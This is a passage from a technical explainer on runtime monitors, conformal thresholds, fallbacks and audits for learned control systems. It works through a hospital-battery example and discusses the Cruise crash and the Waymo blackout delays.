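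$$L = \mu - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

The result falls below L with a probability of at most α, whatever the shape of the distribution, if μ and σ are correct. The system uses the policy if L reaches a required minimum and the fallback if it doesn't. Suppose the hospital's models predict that a trade will leave 170 kWh in the battery, with a standard deviation of 4 kWh. For α = 0.05, L is 170 − 4.36 × 4 = 152.6 kWh, which is above the required minimum of 150 kWh, so the trade can go ahead. With a standard deviation of 5 kWh, L drops to 148.2 kWh and the system uses the fallback.

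**Distance from the training data** can be checked with something as simple as a permitted range for each input. That misses unusual combinations, such as a summer load with a winter temperature, where each value is normal by itself. A nearest-neighbour score catches these combinations by measuring how far an input lies from the most similar training examples. But the designer has to decide how many degrees count as much as one kilowatt, and the score depends heavily on that choice.

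### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested three simple monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was within the approved approach path. Another compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with the training images. The third examined values from the layer just before the network's output and rejected any that lay outside the range seen in correct detections.

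The network was wrong on about 20% of the 2,212 synthetic test images, under a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

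A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal figures in both columns. The image-properties monitor is barely better than that, which is strong evidence that an unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output. The approach-path monitor's results are easier to justify because it is meant to enforce the conditions of use, so it should reject an image from outside them even if the network is right.

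The researchers picked simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and better ones exist. They still conclude that systems with such monitors are available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before an alarm. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from data:

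1. Collect n normal cases that played no part in training, and calculate the monitor's score for each.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. To limit false alarms to a rate ε, take the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ as the threshold.
4. During operation, raise an alarm when a score exceeds it.

With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. A new normal case is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. The argument needs no assumption about how the network works or how the scores are distributed.

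The guarantee limits the rate of false alarms on normal cases but doesn't ensure that the monitor detects abnormal ones, so a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it too. The limit applies to the average rate over all normal cases. If outages made up 1% of the hospital's normal record, a monitor could raise a false alarm in every outage and at no other time, and still meet the 1% limit.

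Calibrating a monitor on failures instead of normal cases limits the rate of missed failures. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) takes this approach to warn test pilots. The monitor uses the last three measurements to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and scores the prediction by its nearest neighbours in recorded flights. It then converts the score into a probability using 50 simulated unsafe flights. In one example of a simulated unsafe flight, the warning value rose near the moment of failure and peaked about 0.25 seconds before it.

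Fifty failures allow only a coarse guarantee. A new failure has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring lower than all 50, so the alarm would have to sound constantly to guarantee a miss rate below about 2%. A quarter-second warning is also too short for most pilots to react to, though an automatic switch could use it.

### When the calibration no longer applies

The ranking argument assumes that calibration and operating cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that changing their order wouldn't change their joint probability. *AdaptNC* (2026), a study of autonomous systems in changing environments, identifies this as the usual assumption behind the standard method. Control systems violate this assumption in several ways.

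The plant changes as a battery ages or a hospital adds equipment, so this winter's cases don't resemble last summer's. The calibration data may also come from a simulator, and systems designed in simulators behave differently in the real world. To account for this difference, *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) proposes more cautious predictions of failure.

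Changing the controller can invalidate the calibration. Suppose engineers measure a plant model's errors while one controller is running, then build a new controller that relies on them. The new controller steers the plant into different states, where the model may be less accurate. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, warn that putting conformal error bounds into a barrier-based controller does not preserve its safety guarantee. If the hospital retrained its policy every month, the same problem would arise after each retraining.

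*Adaptive* conformal methods adjust the margin during operation. In a simple version, if $q_t$ is the margin at step t and $e_t$ is 1 when the error exceeded it and 0 otherwise, then

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \varepsilon)$$

Suppose a model forecasts the critical load 15 minutes ahead, with a step size γ = 20 kW and a target failure rate ε = 0.05. The margin widens by 19 kW whenever the forecast error exceeds it and otherwise narrows by 1 kW, so these changes balance when one forecast in 20 fails. The method works even if the data keeps changing.

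But the margin grows only after a forecast has failed. If a new scanner pushed the load 100 kW beyond the margin, six forecasts in a row would fail over an hour and a half before the margin caught up. In a faster plant, a single large error could carry the system out of its recoverable set before the margin had grown at all. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) both apply adaptive methods to safety. These methods best suit frequent, small errors, not failures as serious as a blackout in a hospital's operating theatres.

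### A deadline for recovering from a fault

A monitor can also step in too early. When a thruster fails, a learned controller that adapts to faults may need time to identify what has changed, and the spacecraft will look out of control in the meantime. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, found that a shield that latched into a safe holding mode could suppress even a capable adaptive controller. In simulation, the controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction, while a conventional controller with no knowledge of the fault recovered from none.

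Shojaei's remedy is a recovery deadline set by conformal prediction. If the learned controller hasn't recovered by the deadline, the shield takes over. The basic calculation is the same as for alarm thresholds, with recovery times as the scores. With 99 recorded recoveries, setting the deadline at the 95th shortest time gives a controller that is going to recover at most a 5% chance of losing control too soon. With the deadline and a rule that takes the adaptation into account, the learned controller kept control 94.5% of the time, and the shield still caught cases where the controller failed to recover.

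The deadline is based on how long recovery usually takes, not on how long the plant can safely wait. If the 95th recovery took 40 seconds but the fallback could save the spacecraft only within 30, the deadline would be useless, so a designer must check it against the recoverable set. The deadline also applies only to faults like those in the calibration data. When Shojaei tested faults beyond the training range, a retrained controller succeeded in only 57–67% of cases, and four times as much data from within that range made it worse.

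### Checking a certificate as the plant moves

Run-time checks can also replace a proof that takes too long. A *neural certificate* is a barrier certificate in the form of a neural network, and it guarantees safety only if its conditions hold in every relevant state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check those conditions only where the plant might go next. Their monitor repeats these steps:

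1. From the present state and the known limits on the policy's commands, it calculates a region that contains every state the plant could reach within a set time.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the plant carries on.
3. Otherwise, the monitor finds the certificate's boundary between the present state and the unsafe one. It checks the conditions on the part of the boundary within reach, one pattern of active neurons at a time, which reduces each check to a set of linear inequalities.
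4. If a condition fails, the monitor warns the system, which can switch to a fallback. The warning then stays on.

Timing matters here, as it does in Simplex. If the monitor observes the plant every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds' notice, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε seconds. With an observation every 0.1 seconds and a fallback that needs ten seconds' notice, each check must cover the next 10.2 seconds.

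The researchers tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another. A conventional verifier proved two small certificates in 50 and 253 seconds, but ran for two hours without a result on one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. It found faults in the eight-layer certificate in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead.

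Those faults don't mean the satellite was about to leave its safe region. A longer look-ahead covers more states that the satellite would never have reached, so some of the extra warnings are probably unnecessary. The guarantee also requires every check to finish on time, but 16 milliseconds is an average. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks can take longer near the certificate's boundary, where a late answer would do most harm, and that a fallback may not act in time if the plant is already close to the edge.

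### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 decision in 10,000 is truly abnormal, and that a monitor detects 99% of abnormal decisions and raises false alarms on 1% of normal ones. In a million decisions, 100 are abnormal and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 normal decisions. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%$$

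If the hospital's learned selector decided once a second, there would be about 864 false alarms a day, or one every 100 seconds. If the fallback kept control for ten minutes after each alarm, the policy would run the plant for only about 14% of the time and hand over to the fallback more than 120 times a day. The hospital would have conventional control most of the time, despite paying for a learned policy, and the constant switching would add wear.

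Waiting for three alarms in a row usually does little to rule out false alarms, because they are rarely independent. If they were, three together would be a one-in-a-million event, but an odd price that lasts for an hour triggers the monitor at every decision. Waiting also uses up time that the fallback may need.

Staff who see a hundred false alarms for each real one have good reason to raise the threshold. The next table shows the effect of raising it, assuming that the scores of normal and abnormal decisions follow bell curves of the same width.

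| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million decisions | Abnormal decisions missed, of 100 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 18 | 45% |

Staff would see the 99% drop in false alarms within a day, but it might take them years to notice that the monitor now misses 18 times as many abnormal decisions.

*From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a program that repairs faults in networks of small connected devices. The full version, which becomes more cautious when its diagnosis is uncertain, acted without human help in 86.8% of cases and broke its operating constraints in 2.7%. Without the extra caution, it acted alone in 92.6% of cases, but violations rose to 6.4% and the rate of confirmed repairs fell from 92.4% to 88.9%.

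### When an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. With the figures above, acting on every alarm is worthwhile if catching an anomaly prevents more than about 101 times the loss caused by a needless handover. This condition is easily met if the anomaly would cut power to the theatres and the handover loses a few cents of trading profit. It may not be met if every handover starts the diesel engine.

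Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out this break-even point for robot arms controlled by large vision-language models. Let p be the share of attempts that fail, B the average saving per failed attempt from stopping it early, counting missed failures as zero, and R the cost of needlessly restarting a good one. In simplified form, the highest false-alarm rate worth tolerating is

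$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{B}{R}$$

To measure the effect of intervening, the researchers saved the simulated robot's state at regular points, then restored it and tried different responses, 128,340 times in all. Even with a detector that spotted every failure immediately, intervening would be worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0–3.3%. The real monitors had thresholds intended to give a 5% false-alarm rate. Standard measures of accuracy and timing favoured those monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms did not give a better result than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

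Many alarms also had no useful response available. In 14 of the 66 failures on one set of tasks, the robot passed through at least one state from which simply carrying on had at least a 50% chance of success, the researchers' standard. Adding a scripted recovery move raised the number of such failures to 34. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm could have done little more than trigger a restart. In other conditions, the recovery move made success less likely.

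Every failure in the study was a robot that ran out of time, so stopping early saved only time. If failures injured people, B would be far larger and a far higher rate of false alarms would be tolerable, so these results don't show that monitors are generally worthless.

A milder response also lowers R. When the hospital's monitor reports an unfamiliar input, the system could raise the limit on energy sales from 150 to 200 kWh for the next hour and leave the policy in control. It could reserve the full handover for a breach of a physical limit, which it can detect without guessing about the policy.

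### Monitors that fail with the policy

Suppose a policy makes one wrong decision in 1,000 and its monitor misses one wrong decision in 100. If the failures are independent, an undetected error occurs once in 100,000 decisions. But if a shared weakness makes the monitor miss half of the policy's errors, an undetected error occurs once in 2,000 decisions, 50 times as often. The rate of undetected errors depends on how often the monitor fails when the policy has failed, which tests of the monitor by itself don't measure.

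Dario and colleagues came close to measuring it by damaging the camera images. The aircraft's position data stayed correct, so the approach-path monitor couldn't detect the damage. The table compares the other two monitors on clean images and three kinds of damage, again as percentages calculated from the published results.

| Images | Network wrong | Image properties: wrong caught / correct rejected | Internal values: wrong caught / correct rejected |
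|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Extreme brightness | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Heavy random noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

Under heavy noise, when the network failed most often, the monitor that used the network's internal values did worse than random. It caught 6% of the wrong outputs and rejected 46% of the correct ones. Dario and colleagues attribute this weakness to the monitor's dependence on the network, since whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. Part of the reason may be that the monitor examines only the boxes the network draws, and there may be none when noise hides the runway completely.

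The image-properties monitor did well on noise and brightness by rejecting every image, which is reasonable when the camera is broken, provided the aircraft can land without it. Neither monitor detected frosted blur, so using a different method from the network's was not enough to guarantee detection.

Shared training data is harder to spot than a shared camera. Five networks trained on the same outage-free year of hospital records may all predict that an empty battery is harmless, and their small disagreement would look like confidence. Training them on different years would help more than adding a sixth network.

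Even a physical limit check fails if the monitor and the policy share a faulty sensor. If the hospital's charge gauge reads too high, both receive the same wrong value. A separate meter on the battery's cable, which adds up the energy going in and out, would reveal the error. The meter's errors build up over weeks, while a voltage-based gauge tends to be wrong just after charging, so the two are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount at the same time.

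Zheng and colleagues recommend that a learned component report its uncertainty, the source of its evidence, and the conditions under which that evidence should hold. Engineers could use this record to discover that two apparently separate signals come from one camera. They can also test for shared failure directly by giving the policy and the monitor the same fault and counting how often both fail.

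## Choosing a fallback that will work when called

A monitor that never raises a false alarm still provides no protection if the fallback then fails. The Simplex proof assumes that the fallback can take over in any recoverable state and keep the plant safe, and whoever chooses the fallback must ensure that it can.

### What a fallback needs

A fallback has to be available when the system calls it and able to take over the task from whatever state the plant is in at that moment. It must not depend on anything the original failure has disabled. It also has to stay safe for as long as the system needs it, which may be longer than the designer expected.

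A fallback's availability can change from week to week. If technicians have taken the hospital's diesel engine apart for servicing, the battery is the only backup for the grid. The 150 kWh limit on energy sales then gives little protection, because it is meant to keep the theatres running until the diesel starts. The shield should check the engine's status and forbid all sales until the engine is back in service.

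A fallback can be safe and still unable to do the job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulated a car that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and finish within a fuel budget while its planner issued faulty commands. A Simplex-style switch that watched only for collisions left the success rate at 44%, the same as with no protection, because a car can miss a checkpoint without hitting anything. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised the rate to 73%. The study ran only 108 simulations per method. Similarly, a 300 kW generator at the hospital would start and run safely but fail to carry a 500 kW load.

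How long the generator can run is easier to calculate. At a typical 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, the hospital's diesel generator burns about 135 litres an hour, so a 3,000-litre tank lasts about 22 hours. A three-day outage would require about 9,700 litres.

Independence is the hardest requirement to check. Suppose each generator fails to start 2% of the time, and a fraction β of those failures come from a cause that stops all the generators together, such as dirty fuel in a common tank. If p is the failure rate of one generator, the chance that all n of them fail is roughly

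$$P_n \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n$$

With β = 0, two generators both fail 0.04% of the time. With β = 0.1, they both fail 0.23% of the time, almost six times as often. Adding a third generator lowers the chance that all of them fail only to 0.20%, because it draws on the same tank, so a second tank would help more.

Even these figures assume that whatever causes the grid failure doesn't also affect the generators. A flood that disables a substation may also reach an engine in the hospital's basement, and monthly tests on dry days don't measure how likely that is.

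### When stopping is not safe

An automated car that can't continue usually stops. Engineers call the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*. As Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal by any objective measure. SAE J3016, which defines the term, excludes safety from its scope.

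A stopped car is stable, but traffic keeps moving around it, so stopping may be the worst choice on a railway crossing, just beyond a blind bend or in front of an ambulance. The right response depends on the situation, as it does for the feedwater valve that has no single safe position.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Where that minimum is set affects how regulators and the public classify these vehicles, because a level 4 system must reach such a condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

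Designers can provide several kinds of stop and rank them. A filing to California's utilities regulator by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) lists the company's *degraded states*, which match the car's response to how well it can still drive.

| State | What has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, with a tolerable effect | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
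| 3 | Enough to put normal driving at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slow to a stop while steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

This is a priority order in which each option is valid only if the car is still able to carry it out. Pulling over is best for traffic but requires the most from the car, while stopping in the lane requires the least. The order does not depend on what might be under the wheels. A separate collision protocol selected the response after an impact, and on 2 October 2023 it selected the wrong one.

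### The Cruise crash

That evening in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find out why its car moved again after stopping. The analysis in Cruise's filing gives this sequence, with times counted from the car's impact with the pedestrian:

1. The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Just before the impact, its lidar sensors could see only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.
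2. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
3. The protocol treated a side impact as less severe. It selected an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car out of traffic, instead of an emergency stop.
4. The car came to rest after 1.78 seconds. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the location.
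5. At 1.83 seconds the car moved off again. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.
6. At 5.8 seconds, a mismatch in wheel rotation put the car into a degraded state, and it came to its final stop at 8.8 seconds.

The software chose the manoeuvre based on where it judged the impact to have occurred. It had also stopped recognising the object as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference to the response, because the protocol treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person. A correct map probably would have prevented the dragging even with the wrong impact location, since the car would have had no reason to leave its lane.

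Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. As on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the selection rule worked as specified but received a false input. The public version of the analysis redacts the protocol's severity tables, so outsiders can't check how the protocol would have handled other impacts.

Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before it moved. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. He also notes that without the wheel mismatch it might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet. The manoeuvre ended because a check detected that the car was not moving as it should, not because the car detected a person.

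To pull over safely, the car needed the correct impact location, an accurate map and a clear space around and beneath it, whereas to stay where it was, it needed only working brakes and a place where a stationary car was tolerable. When a system can't tell which situation it is in, the fallback that relies on fewer uncertain facts is usually the better choice, unless the car is somewhere dangerous to stop, such as a railway crossing.

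Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and told regulators that the updated version would have kept the car stationary in this crash. *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, records the recall and notes that Cruise had since ceased operations.

### Choosing among several certified fallbacks

Cruise's protocol chose a manoeuvre based on the type of impact. Jäger and colleagues instead check whether a given fallback can recover from the state the system is about to enter. Their example is a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of a path along a pavement. Its state is its distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path. The fallbacks are conventional controllers that steer towards a point further along the path.

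Before the robot runs, a program builds a certified region for each fallback in two stages.

**Around the path**, the program looks for an ellipse of states in which the fallback always brings the robot closer to its target, however sharply the path bends within a permitted range. With x for the state, the ellipse has the form

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\, x : x^{\mathsf T} P x \le c \,\}$$

where the matrix P sets its shape and c its size. The program tries several shapes and keeps the one with the largest c that it can prove. Inside this ellipse the guarantee is strong, but the ellipse is small.

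Further out, the program divides the possible bends into narrow ranges and the possible states into cells. For each combination, it calculates everywhere the robot could go during the next 3.5 seconds. If the robot always stays within a metre of the path and ends up in the ellipse, the program adds the cell to the certified region for that range of bends. Otherwise it splits the cell into smaller ones and repeats the check, up to a fixed limit. It also records the longest recovery time. The whole calculation took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop.

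During operation, the robot estimates which bends lie ahead and uses only the states that are certified for all of them:

$$\mathcal{A} = \bigcap_{k \in I} \mathcal{A}_k$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_k$ is the certified region for range k, and I is the set of ranges ahead. A robot on a straight path therefore gets a larger region than one that had to handle every bend.

Jäger and colleagues state that the overlap guarantees recovery even when the bend moves from one range to another partway through, but the separate proofs don't seem to establish this. Each cell's proof covers only a recovery in which the bend stays within one range. A robot could begin to recover on a gentle bend and reach a sharp one halfway, in a state that the proof for the sharp bend doesn't cover.

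The switch makes its decisions as follows:

1. It predicts the state that the policy's command would lead to.
2. It goes through the fallbacks, starting with the one that recovers fastest. If the predicted state lies in any fallback's certified region, the switch lets the command through and remembers that fallback.
3. If no region contains the predicted state, the remembered fallback takes over.
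4. During the recovery, the switch may change to a faster fallback once the predicted state is in that one's region. It never changes back to a slower one, so the fallbacks can't alternate.
5. The policy gets control back when the robot is inside the ellipse.

With several fallbacks, the policy may enter any state that at least one of them can handle. In one study, researchers chose two fallbacks from 24 candidates. One drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 metres per second and recovers sooner. The researchers tested them by reversing the steering of an untrusted controller for three seconds in simulations based on the same equations as the proofs.

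| Fallbacks | Mean recovery time | Mean distance from path at the switch | Largest distance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.82 s | 0.41 m | 0.98 m |
| Fast | 2.34 s | 0.39 m | 0.96 m |
| Both | 2.46 s | 0.44 m | 0.97 m |

The robot never went more than a metre from the path. With both fallbacks, the robot could get 12% further from the path before the system had to switch than with the fast one alone, but recovery was slightly longer. The row for the slow fallback isn't strictly comparable, because the untrusted controller also drove more slowly in those runs.

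The real robot kept to the one-metre limit less reliably. The next table shows the total violations on three circular tracks for different distances that the switch predicted ahead.

| Prediction | Slow fallback | Fast fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 10 in 16 interventions | 9 in 20 | 8 in 12 |
| 0.25 s | 13 in 24 | 14 in 18 | 9 in 16 |
| 0.5 s | 0 in 41 | 0 in 45 | 3 in 43 |
| 0.75 s | 0 in 25 | 0 in 21 | 0 in 24 |

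In theory, predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead is enough. On the hardware, the robot strayed as far as 11.4 metres with that prediction length, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and slow actuators. A longer prediction provides a margin by making the switch act sooner, but the researchers found the right length by trial, and there is no proof yet that it is enough. They propose adding the missing physics to the verification instead.

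At 0.5 seconds, the pair did worse than either fallback alone. The violations happened when the system switched directly to the fast fallback during a recovery. A second fallback gives the policy more freedom to act but adds transitions to test.

In another test, a neural network trained to imitate a human operator controlled the robot on an urban track. With a prediction of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the fallbacks acted about once per run. This shows that the arrangement works with a learned policy, but three runs are too few to show how reliably.

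Checking the regions takes little time. Over 81,749 decisions, the switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, out of a 50-millisecond control period. However, the longest delay was 147 times the average, and longer ones than the researchers observed could occur. They call for a formal timing analysis.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

A certified region would not have helped when Cruise's car misidentified the location of the impact, because the switch would have checked the wrong state. Asking a person before moving is a reasonable defence against that kind of error, but the person then becomes a fallback and has to be available.

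On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a spike in these requests, creating a backlog that delayed responses and added to congestion.

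The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, put the number of stoppages at almost 1,600. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". A filing by San Francisco's emergency agencies lists three events in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response.

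The first-responder hotline that the city's dispatchers use to reach Waymo failed at the same time. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a city hearing summarised by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo blamed the same surge of requests for delays in both remote assistance and the hotline.

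Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car could follow its rule correctly by stopping and asking for help, but the rule depended on somebody answering soon.

### A queue that works until everyone needs it

Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their cars ask for help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rates in the following example are therefore assumptions.

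Suppose each request takes an assistant one minute, and on an ordinary day each car drives for two hours between requests. About 25 requests then arrive every minute. If requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{25} = 5$. A minute with more than 70 requests would be nine standard deviations above the mean, so the staffing looks generous.

Now a power cut makes 1,000 cars in one city ask after every five minutes of driving. The other 2,000 cars still occupy about 17 assistants, which leaves 53. Requests from the affected cars begin to arrive at 200 a minute, and the queue grows. It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting can't ask again. Let N be the number of affected cars, S the minutes per request, c the number of assistants available to them and T the minutes of driving between requests. Once every assistant is busy, c/S requests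 finish each minute, so each car gets one answer every NS/c minutes and stands still for

$$\frac{NS}{c} - T = \frac{1000 \times 1}{53} - 5 \approx 14 \text{ minutes}$$

of each cycle. About 74% of the affected cars are stationary at any moment, and the queue gets close to this level within a quarter of an hour.

| Situation | Driving time between requests | Assistants | Time stopped per request | Affected cars stopped |
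|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 2 hours | 70 | 1 minute | 1% |
| Power cut | 5 minutes | 70 | 14 minutes | 74% |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 5 minutes | 140 | 3 minutes | 38% |
| Power cut, fewer requests | 30 minutes | 70 | 1 minute | 3% |

The real cars were not all on the road or in the dark part of the city, so the table probably overstates the effect, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Staffing based on ordinary days allows for random variation around an average, but not for a shared cause that shifts the average.

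The mistake can get worse as a fleet grows. With 25 independent requests a minute, a margin of six standard deviations requires 55 assistants, or 2.2 per request. With 250 a minute, it requires about 345, or 1.4 per request. A company that relied on this calculation would employ fewer assistants per request as its fleet grew, even though a single power cut could stop more cars.

The hospital's fuel supply has a similar weakness. Suppose 40 buildings each have a 22-hour tank and use the same supplier, which has three tankers that need two hours per delivery. The supplier has ample capacity in ordinary weeks. In a citywide outage, it can make only 33 deliveries before the tanks run dry, so generators at seven buildings run out of fuel even if the roads are clear.

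### What Waymo changed

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, and it said they had worked in smaller outages. During this outage, it suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. It later began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals "more decisively", and promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

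Reducing requests is more effective than hiring, as the last two rows of the table show. But it removes a human check in conditions that the cars seldom meet. Waymo's account gives no figures for how many requests the change avoids or how safely the cars cross without them. The trade-off is similar to the one with false alarms, because every unnecessary request takes time that another car may need.

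Smith suggests that better queue management could also help. If one robotaxi blocks several others, answering it first frees them all, whereas a system that treats each car separately may first answer cars that are still blocked.

Neither change helps if messages can't get through. Axios reported that the power cut also hit cellular networks, and experts it interviewed suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote assistants. Waymo mentioned only the backlog in its explanation. An earthquake could cause both a backlog and a loss of contact, and the cars would then need an onboard fallback that can clear an intersection without remote help.

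### A fallback at every site

In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and sent the best permitted ones to the site. The site's conventional control system checked these settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators could end the learned control at any time, and the conventional rules would take over. The companies reported average energy savings of about 30%. A trial of learned cooling control at two other facilities, published in 2022, reported savings of about 9% and 13%.

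This fallback meets most of the requirements. The conventional rules can handle the full cooling load for as long as necessary, because they did so before the learned system was installed. Each site has its own fallback, so if a fault in the central system affected every site at once, none would have to wait for another to finish using it. Google also kept the learned system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, so the conventional rules are more likely to take over from a state they can handle.

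The two controllers still share the chillers, the pumps and most of the sensors, so switching between them won't restore the flow if a pump breaks, or correct a false temperature reading.

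## What an auditor can inspect

An *audit* is an independent check that the rule in service is the rule somebody approved, and that the evidence for that approval still applies. Proofs and tests describe a system as it was when they were carried out, but a technician can later change a threshold, a supplier can install new weights, or a switch can wear out.

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inspection of Digital Instrumentation and Control (DI&C) System/Software Design* (2025), inspectors at research reactors and similar plants compare the installed digital controls with the approved design, check that the records match conditions in the field, and confirm that qualified people reviewed each change. They also check that the assumptions behind the licence are still valid. They select one or more safety-related activities and review them in as much depth as time allows, with 80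 to 160 hours for each facility, not counting preparation.

### One requirement from hazard to log

An auditor at the hospital could trace a single requirement through six records. This example uses the fixed selector from the priority tables.

| Link | The hospital's record | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A ventilator stops because its supply is off for more than half a second | The hazard list covers all the critical equipment |
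| Requirement | If the grid fails while the battery is fit, the battery takes the load within 0.5 seconds | Meeting the requirement would prevent the hazard |
| Rule | The grid becomes invalid after 0.1 seconds below 85% voltage, and the selector then chooses the battery | The figures match the approved tables |
| Test | Staff open the grid breaker, and power returns after 0.2 seconds | The test exercised this rule on this version |
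| Deployed version | Selector software 3.2 and its fingerprint | The installed files have the same fingerprint as the tested ones |
| Logged transfer | In a real outage, power returned after 0.19 seconds | The hospital measured the time at the load |

A file's *fingerprint* is a short code that a program calculates from its contents. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the code, so an auditor can check whether two long files are identical by comparing their codes.

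Suppose a technician has lowered the voltage threshold from 85% to 75% to avoid needless transfers. The log still looks normal, because most outages take the voltage straight to zero and the battery takes over just as quickly. But the fingerprint no longer matches, so the auditor finds the change before a long sag to 80% leaves the theatres on a poor supply.

The auditor should also trace backwards, from each setting in the installed software to the requirement that justifies it. This reveals functions that nobody asked for, which NRC inspectors also look for. Tracing in either direction misses hazards that nobody listed, so tracing alone would not have prevented the 2005 Boeing 777 upset.

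### Where a learned selector breaks the trace

If a learned policy replaces the fixed selector, an auditor can no longer trace the requirement to the line of code that contains "85%", because a network has no such line. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) contrasts functions inferred from data with functions that programmers code from requirements. Aviation's existing software standards depend on the second kind, because each requirement is supposed to lead to identifiable code.

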